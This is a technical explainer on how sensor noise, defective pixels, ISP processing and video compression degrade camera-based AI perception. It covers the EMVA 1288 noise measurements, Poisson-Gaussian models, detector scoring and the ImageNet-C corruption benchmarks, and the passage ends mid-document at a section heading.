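# Sensor noise, dead pixels and video compression as causes of failure in camera-based AI perception

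## How a camera image is made and how a perception model is scored

Camera-based perception uses cameras and machine-learning models to work out what is in a scene, such as where the road runs, which shapes are people and how far away the next car is. Driver-assistance systems, self-driving cars, surveillance networks and some spacecraft depend on it. The camera never delivers an exact record of the scene. The amount of light reaching each pixel varies randomly, and the electronics add more noise. Some pixels stop responding properly. When video is stored or transmitted, an encoder discards some of the detail. Any of these can lead a model to miss an object or report one that is not there.

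A pedestrian in a dark coat on the far side of a street at night might cover a few hundred pixels of a camera image. A lens focuses light from the scene onto a sensor, and the sensor's output goes through many calculations, and often a video link, before the model produces a result. Ceccarelli and Secci's *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* divides the camera into five parts: the lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image signal processor (ISP). The ISP is the hardware or software that turns the sensor's output into an ordinary picture. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), uses the same division and traces camera faults mainly to the optics, the pixel array and the ISP.

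### From light to a RAW image

The lens focuses light from the coat onto the sensor. Poor focus or water on the glass blurs the patch before any electronics are involved. Even a clean lens sends less light to the edges of the sensor than to its centre. The ISP later multiplies the edge values to compensate, which raises the noise there along with the signal.

The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, one for each pixel, which convert photons into electric charge. A dark coat reflects few photons to the sensor, and their number varies from one exposure to the next. A pixel that collects 25 photons on average will typically be off by about five, a fifth of its signal. This variation, called shot noise, comes from light itself, so better electronics cannot remove it. The circuits that read out the charge add read noise, which does not depend on the scene's brightness.

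Photodiodes measure only brightness, so manufacturers place a red, green or blue filter over each one to capture colour. They usually arrange the filters in the Bayer pattern, which Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. The pattern repeats a two-by-two block with two green filters, one red and one blue.

An amplifier then multiplies the signal by a factor called the gain. In the dark the camera raises the gain, which also amplifies the noise already present. A converter then rounds each value to a whole number, typically with 10 to 14 bits, or 1,024 to 16,384 possible levels. The result is a RAW image, with one number and one colour per pixel. Its values are proportional to the light received. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a dim scene most of these values fall within a narrow range. The coat and the wall behind it may differ by only a few levels.

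### From a RAW image to the model's input

*Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes what a typical ISP does next, though the order varies by manufacturer. The ISP subtracts the small positive value that the sensor reports even in total darkness. It then uses a factory-supplied map to find photodiodes that always read high (hot pixels) or give no output (dead pixels), and replaces their values with estimates from neighbouring pixels. A pixel that fails later is not on the map, so its false value passes to the next step unless the camera can detect new defects.

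Each pixel has measured only one colour, so the ISP next estimates the other two from nearby pixels, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are therefore estimates. In the simplest method, which averages the nearest measurements, a red pixel stuck at its maximum contributes half of the red value at the four pixels beside, above and below it, and a quarter at the four diagonal ones. One bad photodiode therefore produces a coloured patch of three by three pixels. The patch hardly matters on a car door, but it may cover most of a distant person's face.

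White balance then scales the colour channels so that grey objects look grey. Tone mapping fits the sensor's wide range of values into the 8 to 10 bits of an ordinary image. Its usual curve, called gamma, brightens dark areas, which makes both the coat in the shadow and the noise on it more visible.

Denoising reduces noise by averaging pixels that look alike. Too little leaves the image grainy, while too much blurs it. Wang and colleagues warn that denoising can remove fine structures, particularly in dark areas. One such structure is a distant person's leg that is only three pixels wide. It is unclear whether a perception model needs denoising. In *AdaptiveISP* (2024), a learned controller chose processing steps to suit an object detector, and tone mapping was crucial but denoising was not. This result doesn't mean that noise is harmless, since a denoiser may remove about as much detail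 as it restores.

Many systems next compress the image. A codec such as JPEG or H.264 divides the picture into blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. This rounding, called quantisation, sets many of the weak fine patterns to zero. A decoder then rebuilds an image of the original size without those patterns and passes it to the model. A model that runs next to the camera can take the ISP's output directly and avoid this loss.

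Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, followed the noise through such a chain for one consumer camera, a Canon EOS 30D at a fairly high gain. White balance increased the noise, gamma increased it much more, and JPEG compression reduced it. JPEG reduces noise largely by removing weak fine detail, so it can also remove the faint outline of a dark coat.

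### Why the order of the stages matters

In a RAW image, the random errors of neighboring pixels are independent. Demosaicing makes them correlated. For example, suppose that two red pixels have independent errors, each with variance σ², and that the ISP fills the gap between them with their average. The error of the new value has a variance of only σ²/2, so the image looks slightly smoother. But this error is the average of the two original errors, so its correlation with each of them is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

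Real demosaicing algorithms are more sophisticated than this, but they still make the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated. In *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?*, Guo, Jin and colleagues (2024) added independent noise to mosaic images and measured it after demosaicing. The correlation between horizontal neighbours in the red channel rose from practically zero to 0.42 with a classic algorithm, 0.35 with a newer one and 0.13 with the most sophisticated. However, the most sophisticated algorithm's red and green errors at the same pixel had a correlation of 0.90, against 0.48 for the classic one, so much of the dependence had moved from neighbouring pixels to the colour channels within each pixel.

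Correlated noise is harder to average away. Averaging two errors of equal variance halves the variance if they are independent, but leaves 71 per cent of it if their correlation is 0.42. *CFA Bayer image sequence denoising and demosaicking chain* (Buades, 2018) describes how later processing stages turn almost independent sensor noise into coloured spots several pixels wide in the dark parts of an image, where they are difficult to tell from real structure. A model that searches for small shapes also has difficulty distinguishing these spots from real structure.

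For this reason many cameras denoise the RAW image first. According to *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024), noise is much harder to remove after the complete pipeline, especially in low light. The best point in the pipeline to denoise is less settled. Guo and colleagues compared the alternatives by how close the results were to the clean original, measured in decibels, where higher is better. At a moderate noise level, denoising first scored 28.9 on a standard set of photographs and demosaicing first scored 27.8. Demosaicing first rose to 29.9 when they set the denoiser for noise one and a half times as strong as it really was. For heavy noise, denoising partially before demosaicing and again afterwards worked best.

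Adding independent noise to every pixel of a finished photograph creates an image that an ordinary camera would not produce. Testing a model on such images can still show that it is fragile, but the noise levels do not correspond directly to particular levels of darkness or camera gain.

### Random noise, persistent defects and encoding losses

The degradations along this chain differ in how they behave over time, and that decides how an engineer can find and treat them.

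Shot noise and read noise change with every frame, so they can be measured by photographing a still scene repeatedly and checking how much each pixel varies. Averaging the frames reduces this noise. Delbracio and colleagues note that it falls with the square root of the number of frames, so averaging sixteen frames leaves a quarter of it. This works only while nothing moves, which limits its use on a street.

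Such averaging does not correct a defective pixel, because the error is the same each time. Nor does it remove fixed-pattern noise, which consists of lasting differences between pixels, rows or columns. These errors can still vary with conditions. A hot pixel, for example, gets brighter with heat and longer exposure. Hot pixels stand out in a frame taken in complete darkness, and dead pixels in a frame of a uniformly bright surface. The remedy is to map the defects and correct each one, preferably before demosaicing spreads the error.

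The detail an encoder discards depends on the picture, the settings and the available data rate. Repeated shots of a still scene may all lack the same detail, and only a comparison with the uncompressed original shows what was lost. Later processing cannot recover it with certainty, though software may fill in something plausible. The remedies are therefore to encode at a higher data rate or with better settings, or to train the model on compressed images.

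### Scoring a detector

Engineers can test a camera's image quality without a perception model. IEEE 2020-2024, a standard for automotive image quality, specifies test methods for noise, flare, dynamic range and other attributes (IEEE, 2025). Measuring how much a given amount of noise harms perception requires scoring the model as well.

Most of the evidence concerns detectors, models that draw a box around each object and name its class. A detector assigns each box a confidence, and the system using it ignores boxes below some threshold. Researchers check each box against one drawn by a person. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover to get the intersection over union (IoU), and a common rule accepts a match above 0.5. A matched box is a true positive, an unmatched box is a false positive, and an unmatched object is a false negative. Precision is the share of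 the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects it finds.

Suppose four people, A to D, are standing in a street at night and the detector returns five boxes. In each row, the last two columns cover all boxes from the first row down to that one.

| Confidence | What the box covers | IoU | Correct at 0.5? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | A, near | 0.88 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
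| 0.90 | B, near | 0.81 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | a litter bin | 0 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | C, distant | 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | D, distant | 0.45 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) condenses the table into one number. It is the average, over all levels of recall, of the best precision the detector achieves at that level or higher. Here precision is 1.00 for the first half of the recall range, 0.75 for the next quarter, and zero for the last quarter, which the detector never reaches. AP is therefore 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Lowering the IoU threshold to 0.4 would make person D count and raise AP to 0.90, while raising it to 0.75 would exclude person C and lower AP to 0.50. The benchmark COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over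 classes, thresholds or both, depending on the study.

If the street gets darker and the confidence for person C falls from 0.55 to 0.25, with nothing else changed, AP falls only from 0.69 to 0.65. But a car that ignores boxes below 0.3 now misses C, so its recall drops from 0.75 to 0.50. AP depends on the ranking of the boxes, while a working system uses a fixed threshold. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026), a study of detection with laser sensors, therefore reports precision and recall at a confidence of 0.3 as well as mAP. It treats recall as more critical for pedestrians and cyclists, because a miss is more serious than a false alarm.

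### Who disappears in the average

An error of a few pixels matters more for distant objects because they are smaller in the image. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a person 1.7 metres tall and 22 metres away is about 190 pixels high in the street images of the Cityscapes dataset. At 110 metres, the same person would be 38 pixels high and perhaps 16 wide. If the detector places its box six pixels too far to the left, the IoU is still 0.86 for the near person but only 0.45 for the distant one, who therefore counts as missed.

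A detector's average score over a whole dataset can hide poor performance on small objects. In *Dem2TA*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on simulated RAW versions of COCO photographs. With demosaicing alone, it reached an AP of 26.4 out of 100. Adding white balance, colour correction and gamma raised this to 31.3. AP for small objects, which COCO defines as covering less than 32 by 32 pixels, rose from 7.9 to 9.5, while AP for large objects reached 49.6.

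The same problem affects segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. For each class, IoU is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number that either the model or the human annotator assigned to that class. The person at 22 metres covers about 25 times as many pixels as the one at 110 metres, so missing the distant person barely changes the score. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) notes this bias towards large objects and adds a second score that gives small ones more weight.

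An average score can also hide failures to detect the closest people. In a Cityscapes test set, Feifel and colleagues counted 348 clearly visible pedestrians in the foreground, which they defined as the 22 metres needed for an emergency stop from 30 km/h under their assumptions, and 1,269 beyond it. A fault that made a detector miss one foreground pedestrian in ten would lower recall across both groups by only about two percentage points. Of the four detector designs they compared, the one that came second on the standard pedestrian score came last for people in the foreground, once they disregarded false alarms close to a real person.

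## The EMVA 1288 standard and the mathematics of sensor noise

Whether a detector finds a person in a dark street depends partly on how much noise the camera produces at that light level. Camera makers have a common method for measuring this noise, the EMVA 1288 standard. The European Machine Vision Association (EMVA), a trade body for companies that make cameras and related equipment, released the first part in 2005 and reports that camera producers worldwide use the standard in their production lines. Release 4.0 (EMVA, 2021) divides it into two documents. "Linear" covers sensors whose output rises in proportion to the light, while "General" also covers non-linear cameras and those that process the image internally.

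The standard sets out how to measure and report noise but does not limit it, so a very noisy camera can comply. Manufacturers certify their own compliance by publishing a datasheet with all the mandatory measurements from at least one camera.

In spring 2026 the standard was still being turned into ISO 24942. EMVA proposed the move in 2023. ISO's technical committee for photography accepted the proposal in October 2024 and set up a working group (EMVA, 2024). In Wiley Industry News' *Transformation of EMVA 1288 into ISO 24942* (2025), EMVA's managing director names cars and smartphones among the growing uses that an ISO standard could reach. The project record for ISO's *Cameras and image sensors used for machine vision applications* (2026) shows only a committee draft, on which a ballot opened on 28 April 2026, so *Image Sensor Noise model for Image System Simulation* (Koren, 2026) is premature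 in describing EMVA 1288 as "now also ISO 24942".

### The photon transfer curve

During an exposure, an average of μ_p photons strike a pixel. A fraction η of them, called the quantum efficiency, each release one electron, so the pixel collects μ_e = ημ_p electrons on average. Photons arrive independently of one another, and the number of electrons therefore follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean:

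σ_e² = μ_e

The sensor's electronics add read noise, and random variation in the number of electrons that heat releases inside the sensor adds more. EMVA 1288 combines the two as dark noise, with a standard deviation of σ_d electrons, and treats it as Gaussian and independent of the signal. In a short exposure at moderate temperature, dark noise is mostly read noise.

The camera then converts electrons into digital levels. The gain K is the number of levels per electron, and multiplying a quantity by K multiplies its variance by K². Rounding to a whole level adds an error that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −½ and +½. The variance of such an error, σ_q², is the average of x² over that interval, or 1/12. All these errors are independent, so their variances add:

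σ_y² = K²σ_d² + K²σ_e² + σ_q²

Nobody can count the electrons directly, but the output is easy to read. If μ_y is the mean output and μ_y.dark the mean output in darkness, then light contributes μ_y − μ_y.dark = Kμ_e levels. Since σ_e² = μ_e, the term K²σ_e² is K times Kμ_e, which gives

σ_y² = K²σ_d² + σ_q² + K(μ_y − μ_y.dark)

This equation describes a straight line. When the variance of the output is plotted against its mean above the dark level, the slope is the gain K and the intercept at zero light is K²σ_d² + σ_q². This plot is called the photon transfer curve.

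EMVA illustrates its methods with a simulated 12-bit camera that has a gain of 0.1 levels per electron and a dark noise of 30 electrons. The equation gives a variance of 9.08 in darkness and 109.08 at a signal 1,000 levels above the dark level. An engineer could calculate the gain and dark noise from those two variances. The variance rises by 100 over 1,000 levels, so the gain is 0.1. Subtracting 1/12 from 9.08 leaves 9, whose square root is 3, and dividing 3 by the gain gives a dark noise of 30 electrons.

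The method finds the number of electrons from the noise alone, without a calibrated lamp. Measuring quantum efficiency does require one, because quantum efficiency is the ratio of electrons to photons, and EMVA puts the accuracy of such calibrations at 3 to 5 per cent.

For a full measurement, EMVA asks for uniform light on the bare sensor and at least 50 exposure levels, with two images at each. The engineer fits the line only up to 70 per cent of saturation, well below the level at which clipping would reduce the variance. If the local slope differs from K by 3 per cent or more on average, the Linear document does not apply. The method also works outside industrial cameras. *Implementation of EMVA 1288 Standard Release 4.0 for Characterization of Image Sensors* (2023) applies it to the sensor of a commercial DSLR.

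### Why two images at each level

Fixed-pattern noise adds to the spread of values across a single image, so that spread overstates the random noise. Under EMVA 1288, the engineer therefore subtracts one image from another taken at the same exposure. Suppose the average level is 100 and one pixel always reads four levels too high. If its random errors in the two images are +3 and −1, it reads 107 and then 103. Subtracting cancels the permanent error and leaves only the difference between the random ones, 3 − (−1) = 4. Over the whole sensor, the variance of these differences is twice the variance of the random noise, so the engineer halves it.

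The engineer can also measure the permanent part of the noise from the same two images, by multiplying each pixel's deviation from the mean in one image by its deviation in the other and averaging the products over the sensor. The random errors cancel out because their products are positive about as often as negative, which leaves the average square of the permanent deviations. With a million pixels, two images are enough to estimate the random variance to within about 0.14 per cent.

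### Signal-to-noise ratio in the dark

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the mean signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Ignoring quantisation, it is

SNR = μ_e / √(σ_d² + μ_e)

The table assumes a read noise of 3 electrons and no other dark noise. Its last column shows the SNR without read noise.

| Electrons collected | Shot noise | Total noise | SNR | SNR without read noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
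| 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 31.5 | 31.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

At 1,000 electrons, read noise makes almost no difference, so a better amplifier would barely improve the SNR. Shot noise and read noise are equal at nine electrons, the square of the read noise, and below that level read noise dominates. Halving the light lowers the SNR by 30 per cent at 1,000 electrons but by 42 per cent at ten, and by more at lower levels.

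EMVA defines a sensor's absolute sensitivity threshold as the exposure at which the SNR is 1. Setting the formula equal to 1 gives μ_e = ½ + √(σ_d² + ¼), or 3.54 electrons here. At a quantum efficiency of 50 per cent, the pixel needs about seven photons to reach this threshold.

An object can still be visible when its individual pixels are close to this threshold. Suppose a dark coat yields 10 electrons per pixel and the wall behind it 14. The difference between one coat pixel and one wall pixel is 4 electrons, with a noise of √(9 + 10 + 9 + 14), or 6.5, so the SNR is only 0.6. If a model could average a leg 3 pixels wide and 12 high, and compare it with an equal area of wall, the SNR would be six times higher, at 3.7. This assumes independent errors, which is realistic in a RAW image but not after demosaicing. Distance and darkness are worse together because a smaller figure leaves fewer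 pixels to average.

Heat raises the dark noise by releasing electrons. Their number also follows a Poisson distribution, so its average adds directly to the variance. A dark current of 10 electrons per second adds only a third of an electron in an exposure of 1/30 second. If heat multiplied the current by 64, the current would add 21 electrons. Dark noise would then rise from about 3 electrons to 5.5, and the SNR of a ten-electron signal would fall from 2.3 to 1.6.

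Earlier releases of the standard assumed that dark current doubles over a fixed temperature interval. EMVA dropped this rule from Release 4.0 because many modern sensors do not follow it. But measuring dark current at several temperatures is optional, so a compliant datasheet may not show how a camera performs behind a hot windscreen.

### DSNU, PRNU and patterns in rows and columns

In a linear sensor, pixels can differ permanently in their output in darkness and in their sensitivity to light. EMVA calls the first variation dark signal nonuniformity (DSNU) and the second photo response nonuniformity (PRNU).

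DSNU is the standard deviation between pixels in darkness, divided by the gain to express it in electrons. To find PRNU, the engineer subtracts the variance between pixels in darkness from the variance at half saturation, then divides the square root of the result by the mean signal, which gives a percentage. For detailed maps, EMVA recommends averaging 100 to 500 images, because the random noise in one image is typically at least as large as the permanent differences between pixels. A filter then removes gradual changes across the sensor, which may come from uneven lighting.

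With both terms included, the formula becomes

SNR_total = μ_e / √(σ_d² + DSNU² + μ_e + PRNU²μ_e²)

The noise from PRNU grows in proportion to the signal, while shot noise grows only with the square root of the signal. With a PRNU of 1 per cent, the two are equal at 10,000 electrons, where √10,000 and 0.01 × 10,000 are both 100. Together they give 141 electrons of noise, which reduces the SNR from 100 to 71. A PRNU of 1 per cent also limits the SNR to at most 100, however bright the scene.

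PRNU is mainly a daytime problem, because at a signal of ten electrons a PRNU of 1 per cent contributes only a tenth of an electron of noise. DSNU matters more at night. A DSNU of 3 electrons would lower the SNR at ten electrons from 2.3 to 1.9, unless the camera subtracts a stored dark image taken under similar conditions.

Release 4.0 also divides the permanent variance into three parts:

s_y² = s_row² + s_col² + s_pixel²

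The engineer finds the row part by averaging each row across the whole sensor, which nearly eliminates the differences between single pixels, and then measuring how much the row averages vary. The column part is measured the same way. Suppose random pixel noise is 3 electrons and the rows differ by 1. Averaging 16 neighbours in the same row reduces the pixel noise to 0.75 electrons but leaves the row error at 1, so a stripe that can't be detected from any single pixel can become the larger error. EMVA notes that such patterns are easy for people to see and also disturb many image-processing operations.

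The standard requires histograms of pixel deviations, from which users can count defective pixels by their own criteria. It sets no threshold for calling a pixel defective.

### The Poisson-Gaussian model

Measuring a bare sensor under uniform light is impossible for someone who has only its photographs. Foi, Trimeche and colleagues (2008), in *Practical Poissonian-Gaussian Noise Modeling and Fitting for Single-Image Raw-Data*, provided a practical alternative. Their Poisson-Gaussian model combines Poisson shot noise with Gaussian read noise. If x is the pixel value without noise, the variance is

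σ² = ax + b

This is the photon transfer line again, with a as the gain and b as the signal-independent variance. The algorithm finds parts of a single RAW image that appear to have the same underlying brightness throughout, measures the mean and spread in each, and fits the curve to these measurements.

Researchers often replace the Poisson part with a Gaussian of the same variance to make calculations easier. This is known as the heteroscedastic Gaussian model because the width of the Gaussian depends on brightness. At an average of 1,000 electrons, the two distributions are almost identical. At an average of three electrons, the count reaches eight in 1.2 per cent of pixels under the Poisson distribution and 0.5 per cent under the Gaussian. In a two-megapixel image, that is about 24,000 bright pixels under the Poisson distribution and 9,000 under the Gaussian.

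The 2008 model also includes clipping. A camera cannot store a value above its maximum, and many files contain no negative values. If a pixel in complete darkness has a read noise of 3 electrons and the camera sets every negative value to zero, the average reading rises from 0 to 1.2 electrons and the standard deviation falls from 3 to 1.75. The pixel appears brighter and less noisy than it is, and averaging more frames will not correct the error. Under EMVA 1288, the engineer avoids this by adding an offset large enough that fewer than about 0.5 per cent of pixels read zero.

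### Simulating a camera from one photograph

Koren, who founded the image-testing company Imatest, uses a similar equation to predict how a whole camera will perform. The model adds PRNU to the Poisson-Gaussian terms:

σ² = k_dark² + k_shot²V + k_PRNU²V²

V is the signal as a fraction of the maximum. Koren photographs a chart with 36 grey patches, the brightest at least 1,000 times as bright as the darkest, and measures the mean and noise of each patch in the RAW file. A least-squares program then finds the three coefficients. One image can be enough, but random noise and DSNU are indistinguishable in a single image, so k_dark includes both.

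For a 24-megapixel camera, the coefficients were 0.000162 for dark noise, 0.0055 for shot noise and 0.0054 for PRNU. The paper labels these values as squares, but Koren's slides for the same work label them as the coefficients themselves. The slides must be right, because if the values were squares, a pixel would saturate at about 180 electrons. Full scale is therefore about 33,000 electrons, dark noise is 5.4 electrons and PRNU is 0.54 per cent. PRNU would equal shot noise only at a signal slightly above full scale.

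To test the model, Koren compared real and simulated images at a normal sensitivity setting of 100 and at 3200, which represents very dim light. For the dim case, the simulator divided the brightness by 32, added the noise and multiplied the result by 32. With the same coefficients, the signal from an object at 1 per cent of full scale would drop from 331 electrons to 10, and its SNR from about 17 to 1.7.

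Koren scored the images by information capacity, a measure that combines contrast, sharpness and noise into the number of bits a pixel can convey. At the dim setting, the real and simulated results differed by about 12 per cent. This is encouraging for such a simple model, but the test used one camera and no detector.

The coefficients can also come from an EMVA datasheet, but Koren's conversion squares the average number of thermal electrons before adding it to the variance, while the standard adds the number itself. For 21 thermal electrons, Koren's formula adds 441 instead of 21, which would greatly exaggerate the noise of a hot sensor.

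Many car cameras use high-dynamic-range sensors, which combine several operating ranges to cover both headlights and shadows. At the transitions between ranges, the noise jumps and the SNR drops abruptly. Koren leaves these sensors to future work.

### Where the model fails

The photon transfer equation assumes that noise in each pixel is independent of its neighbours. EMVA therefore excludes demosaiced, denoised or sharpened images from the Linear document. The General document (EMVA, 2021) treats cameras that output such images as black boxes and compares only the light going in with the values coming out.

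Suppose the ISP applies a gamma curve in which output is proportional to light raised to the power 0.45. A 10 per cent change in light then changes the output by only about 4.5 per cent. The relative noise shrinks by the same factor, so a pixel with an SNR of 9 before the curve has an SNR of 20 after it, although the camera has collected no more light. The General document corrects for this by using the slope of the curve. It still assumes that noise is independent from one frame to the next, which is untrue of cameras that denoise video by averaging successive frames.

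Even in RAW images, the Poisson-Gaussian model becomes inaccurate when there is very little light. For *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020) took photographs with the lens capped and the shortest possible exposure. Most of the read noise looked Gaussian, but extreme values were more common than a Gaussian predicts. A distribution with heavier tails fitted much better. In one example, its R² (a measure of fit whose maximum is 1) was 0.972, against 0.886 for the Gaussian. If read noise were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 electrons, a two-megapixel camera would produce a pixel more than 15 electrons too bright only about once every two frames. Heavy tails make such pixels more common, and each one can look like a hot pixel that vanishes in the next frame.

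The dark images also contained horizontal stripes. Wei and colleagues model them as a random offset shared by all the pixels in a row, which breaks the assumption that each pixel's noise is independent. If the offsets change from frame to frame, a stored correction map cannot remove them.

To measure how much these details matter, the researchers trained the same denoising network on several kinds of artificial noise. They then tested it on real photographs from a Sony camera, taken with exposures 100 to 300 times shorter than those of the clean reference images. The scores are in decibels.

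| Noise in the training images | 100 times shorter | 300 times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian read noise and Gaussian shot noise | 37.1 | 31.9 |
| Gaussian read noise and Poisson shot noise | 38.3 | 33.4 |
| Heavy-tailed read noise and Poisson shot noise | 39.1 | 35.7 |
| The same, with row noise | 39.2 | 36.0 |
| The same, with row noise and quantisation | 39.3 | 36.3 |
| Real noisy photographs paired with clean ones | 38.6 | 36.3 |

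In the darker case, the full model gained 4.4 decibels over the heteroscedastic Gaussian, equivalent to cutting the mean squared error by nearly two thirds. It also performed as well as training on real pairs. More than half of the gain came from the heavy-tailed read noise and about a third from using a true Poisson distribution. Row noise added only 0.3 decibels, though this score averages over all pixels and may understate the effect of a visible stripe.

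The advantage varied between cameras. On another set of photographs, taken at exposures 200 times too short, the full model beat the simpler one by 4.4 decibels on a Sony camera and 2.4 on a Nikon. On two Canon cameras, the simpler model scored slightly higher in three of four comparisons, although the full model scored higher or tied on a second measure, which compares image structure. The simpler model may therefore be adequate for some sensors even in near darkness. All these scores measure how closely a restored picture resembles a clean one, and a detector's performance might not follow the same pattern.

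The extended study *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2021) found that read noise does not average to zero in extreme darkness. Modern sensors suppress most thermal electrons, but high gain amplifies the remainder, and the resulting offset differs between the colour channels. This gives the picture a colour cast that averaging cannot remove. The paper associates moonlight with about ten photons per pixel and starlight with about one, so an ordinary camera on an unlit road can operate in this range.

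Later researchers have relied more on measurements from individual cameras. *Learning Physics-Informed Noise Models from Dark Frames for Low-Light Raw Image Denoising* (2023) learns a noise model from images taken in darkness. It argues that models trained on pairs of noisy and clean photographs can learn defects in the pairs as if they were sensor noise. *SNIC* (2025) uses calibrated noise models to create more than 6,000 noisy images of 30 scenes, in both RAW and processed form. Its four sensors come from two smartphones, a compact camera and a DSLR, so the dataset includes no automotive sensor.

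## ImageNet-C and the driving benchmarks built on it

Researchers usually measure how noise affects a perception model by adding it to clean test photographs and counting the errors, because a camera's noise measurements do not show how many more mistakes the model will make. Many of these tests follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). ImageNet-C builds on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that a model must sort into 1,000 classes.

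Hendrycks and Dietterich altered ImageNet's validation photographs with 15 kinds of corruption:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five severities each, producing 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how a model performs on unfamiliar ones.

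Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If E_s is the model's error rate at severity s and A_s is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE = (E_1 + E_2 + E_3 + E_4 + E_5) / (A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_4 + A_5)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, had an mCE of 76.7. It scored 80 for Gaussian noise, 82 for shot noise, 83 for impulse noise and 77 for JPEG. On clean photographs it made 55 per cent as many errors as AlexNet, so it lost much of its advantage on noisy images.

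A second measure subtracts each model's error rate on clean images from its error rates on corrupted ones, so it counts only the errors that corruption adds. ResNet-50 scored 105 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. It was far more accurate than AlexNet on clean photographs but lost about as much accuracy when they were corrupted. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) reported in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that ResNet-50 averaged 39.2 per cent accuracy on the corrupted images, against about 76 per cent on clean ones.

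### How strong the noise is

The released code sets the strength of each corruption with five constants. The table lists the constants for full-size images, taken from yamle, an open-source library that adapts the original code.

| Corruption | What the constant means | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation, as a fraction of full brightness | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
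| Shot noise | Average count for a white pixel | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | Share of colour values set to minimum or maximum | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| JPEG | Quality setting | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

For shot noise, the code multiplies each pixel value by the constant, draws a random count from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the result, divides that count by the constant, and caps the new value at full brightness. At the harshest setting, a white pixel averages three counts in each colour channel, or about six photons if each count represents one electron and the sensor's quantum efficiency is 50 per cent.

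Under the Poisson distribution, a channel that should be at its maximum comes out black 5 per cent of the time, at one third of full brightness 15 per cent of the time, and at two thirds 22 per cent of the time. It stays at its maximum the other 58 per cent of the time. The code samples the three channels separately, so only about one white pixel in five remains white, and most of the others take on a random tint.

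The camera that Koren measured holds about 33,000 electrons at full scale. Three electrons would be 1/11,000 of that, and even the mildest setting, 60 electrons, would be less than 1/500. ImageNet photographs are also small, and shrinking a photograph averages many sensor pixels into one, which reduces noise. The original exposure would therefore have to be even darker to leave this much noise.

The other constants are severe too. At severity 5, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 97 levels out of 255, and impulse noise changes at least one colour value in 61 per cent of pixels, far more than are defective in any working camera. The JPEG quality settings run from 25 down to 7, while ordinary photographs typically use 75 or more. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved every corrupted image as a lightly compressed JPEG, so their noise tests include a little compression.

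### Fine detail

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 begins with small filters that slide over the image and respond to edges and textures. Suppose one filter subtracts the average of three pixels on the left from the average of three on the right. Its output is zero on a bare wall and 20 at the edge of a coat 20 levels darker than the wall. Gaussian noise at severity 3 has a standard deviation of 46 levels, which gives the filter's output a standard deviation of about 37 even on the bare wall. The coat's edge is then weaker than the false edges around it. Later layers can average out some of this noise, but training on clean photographs does little to develop this ability.

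*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) tested how much networks depend on fine detail. It treated each image as a sum of waves, from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to patterns a few pixels wide (high frequencies). Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it overwhelms the fine detail first. A network trained and tested on ImageNet pictures with the low frequencies removed still classified more than half of them correctly, using patterns that people can barely see.

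They then added one wave at a time to the test images, always at the same strength. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. A network trained with Gaussian noise resisted the high frequencies much better but was slightly worse at the lowest. This fits the results on whole corruptions, where training with noise helped against noise and many kinds of blur but hurt performance in fog and at low contrast. The experiment changed only the input, so it does not show which layers of the network fail.

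Frequency is also an incomplete explanation. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as the benchmark's fog, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent.

### Shifted statistics inside the network

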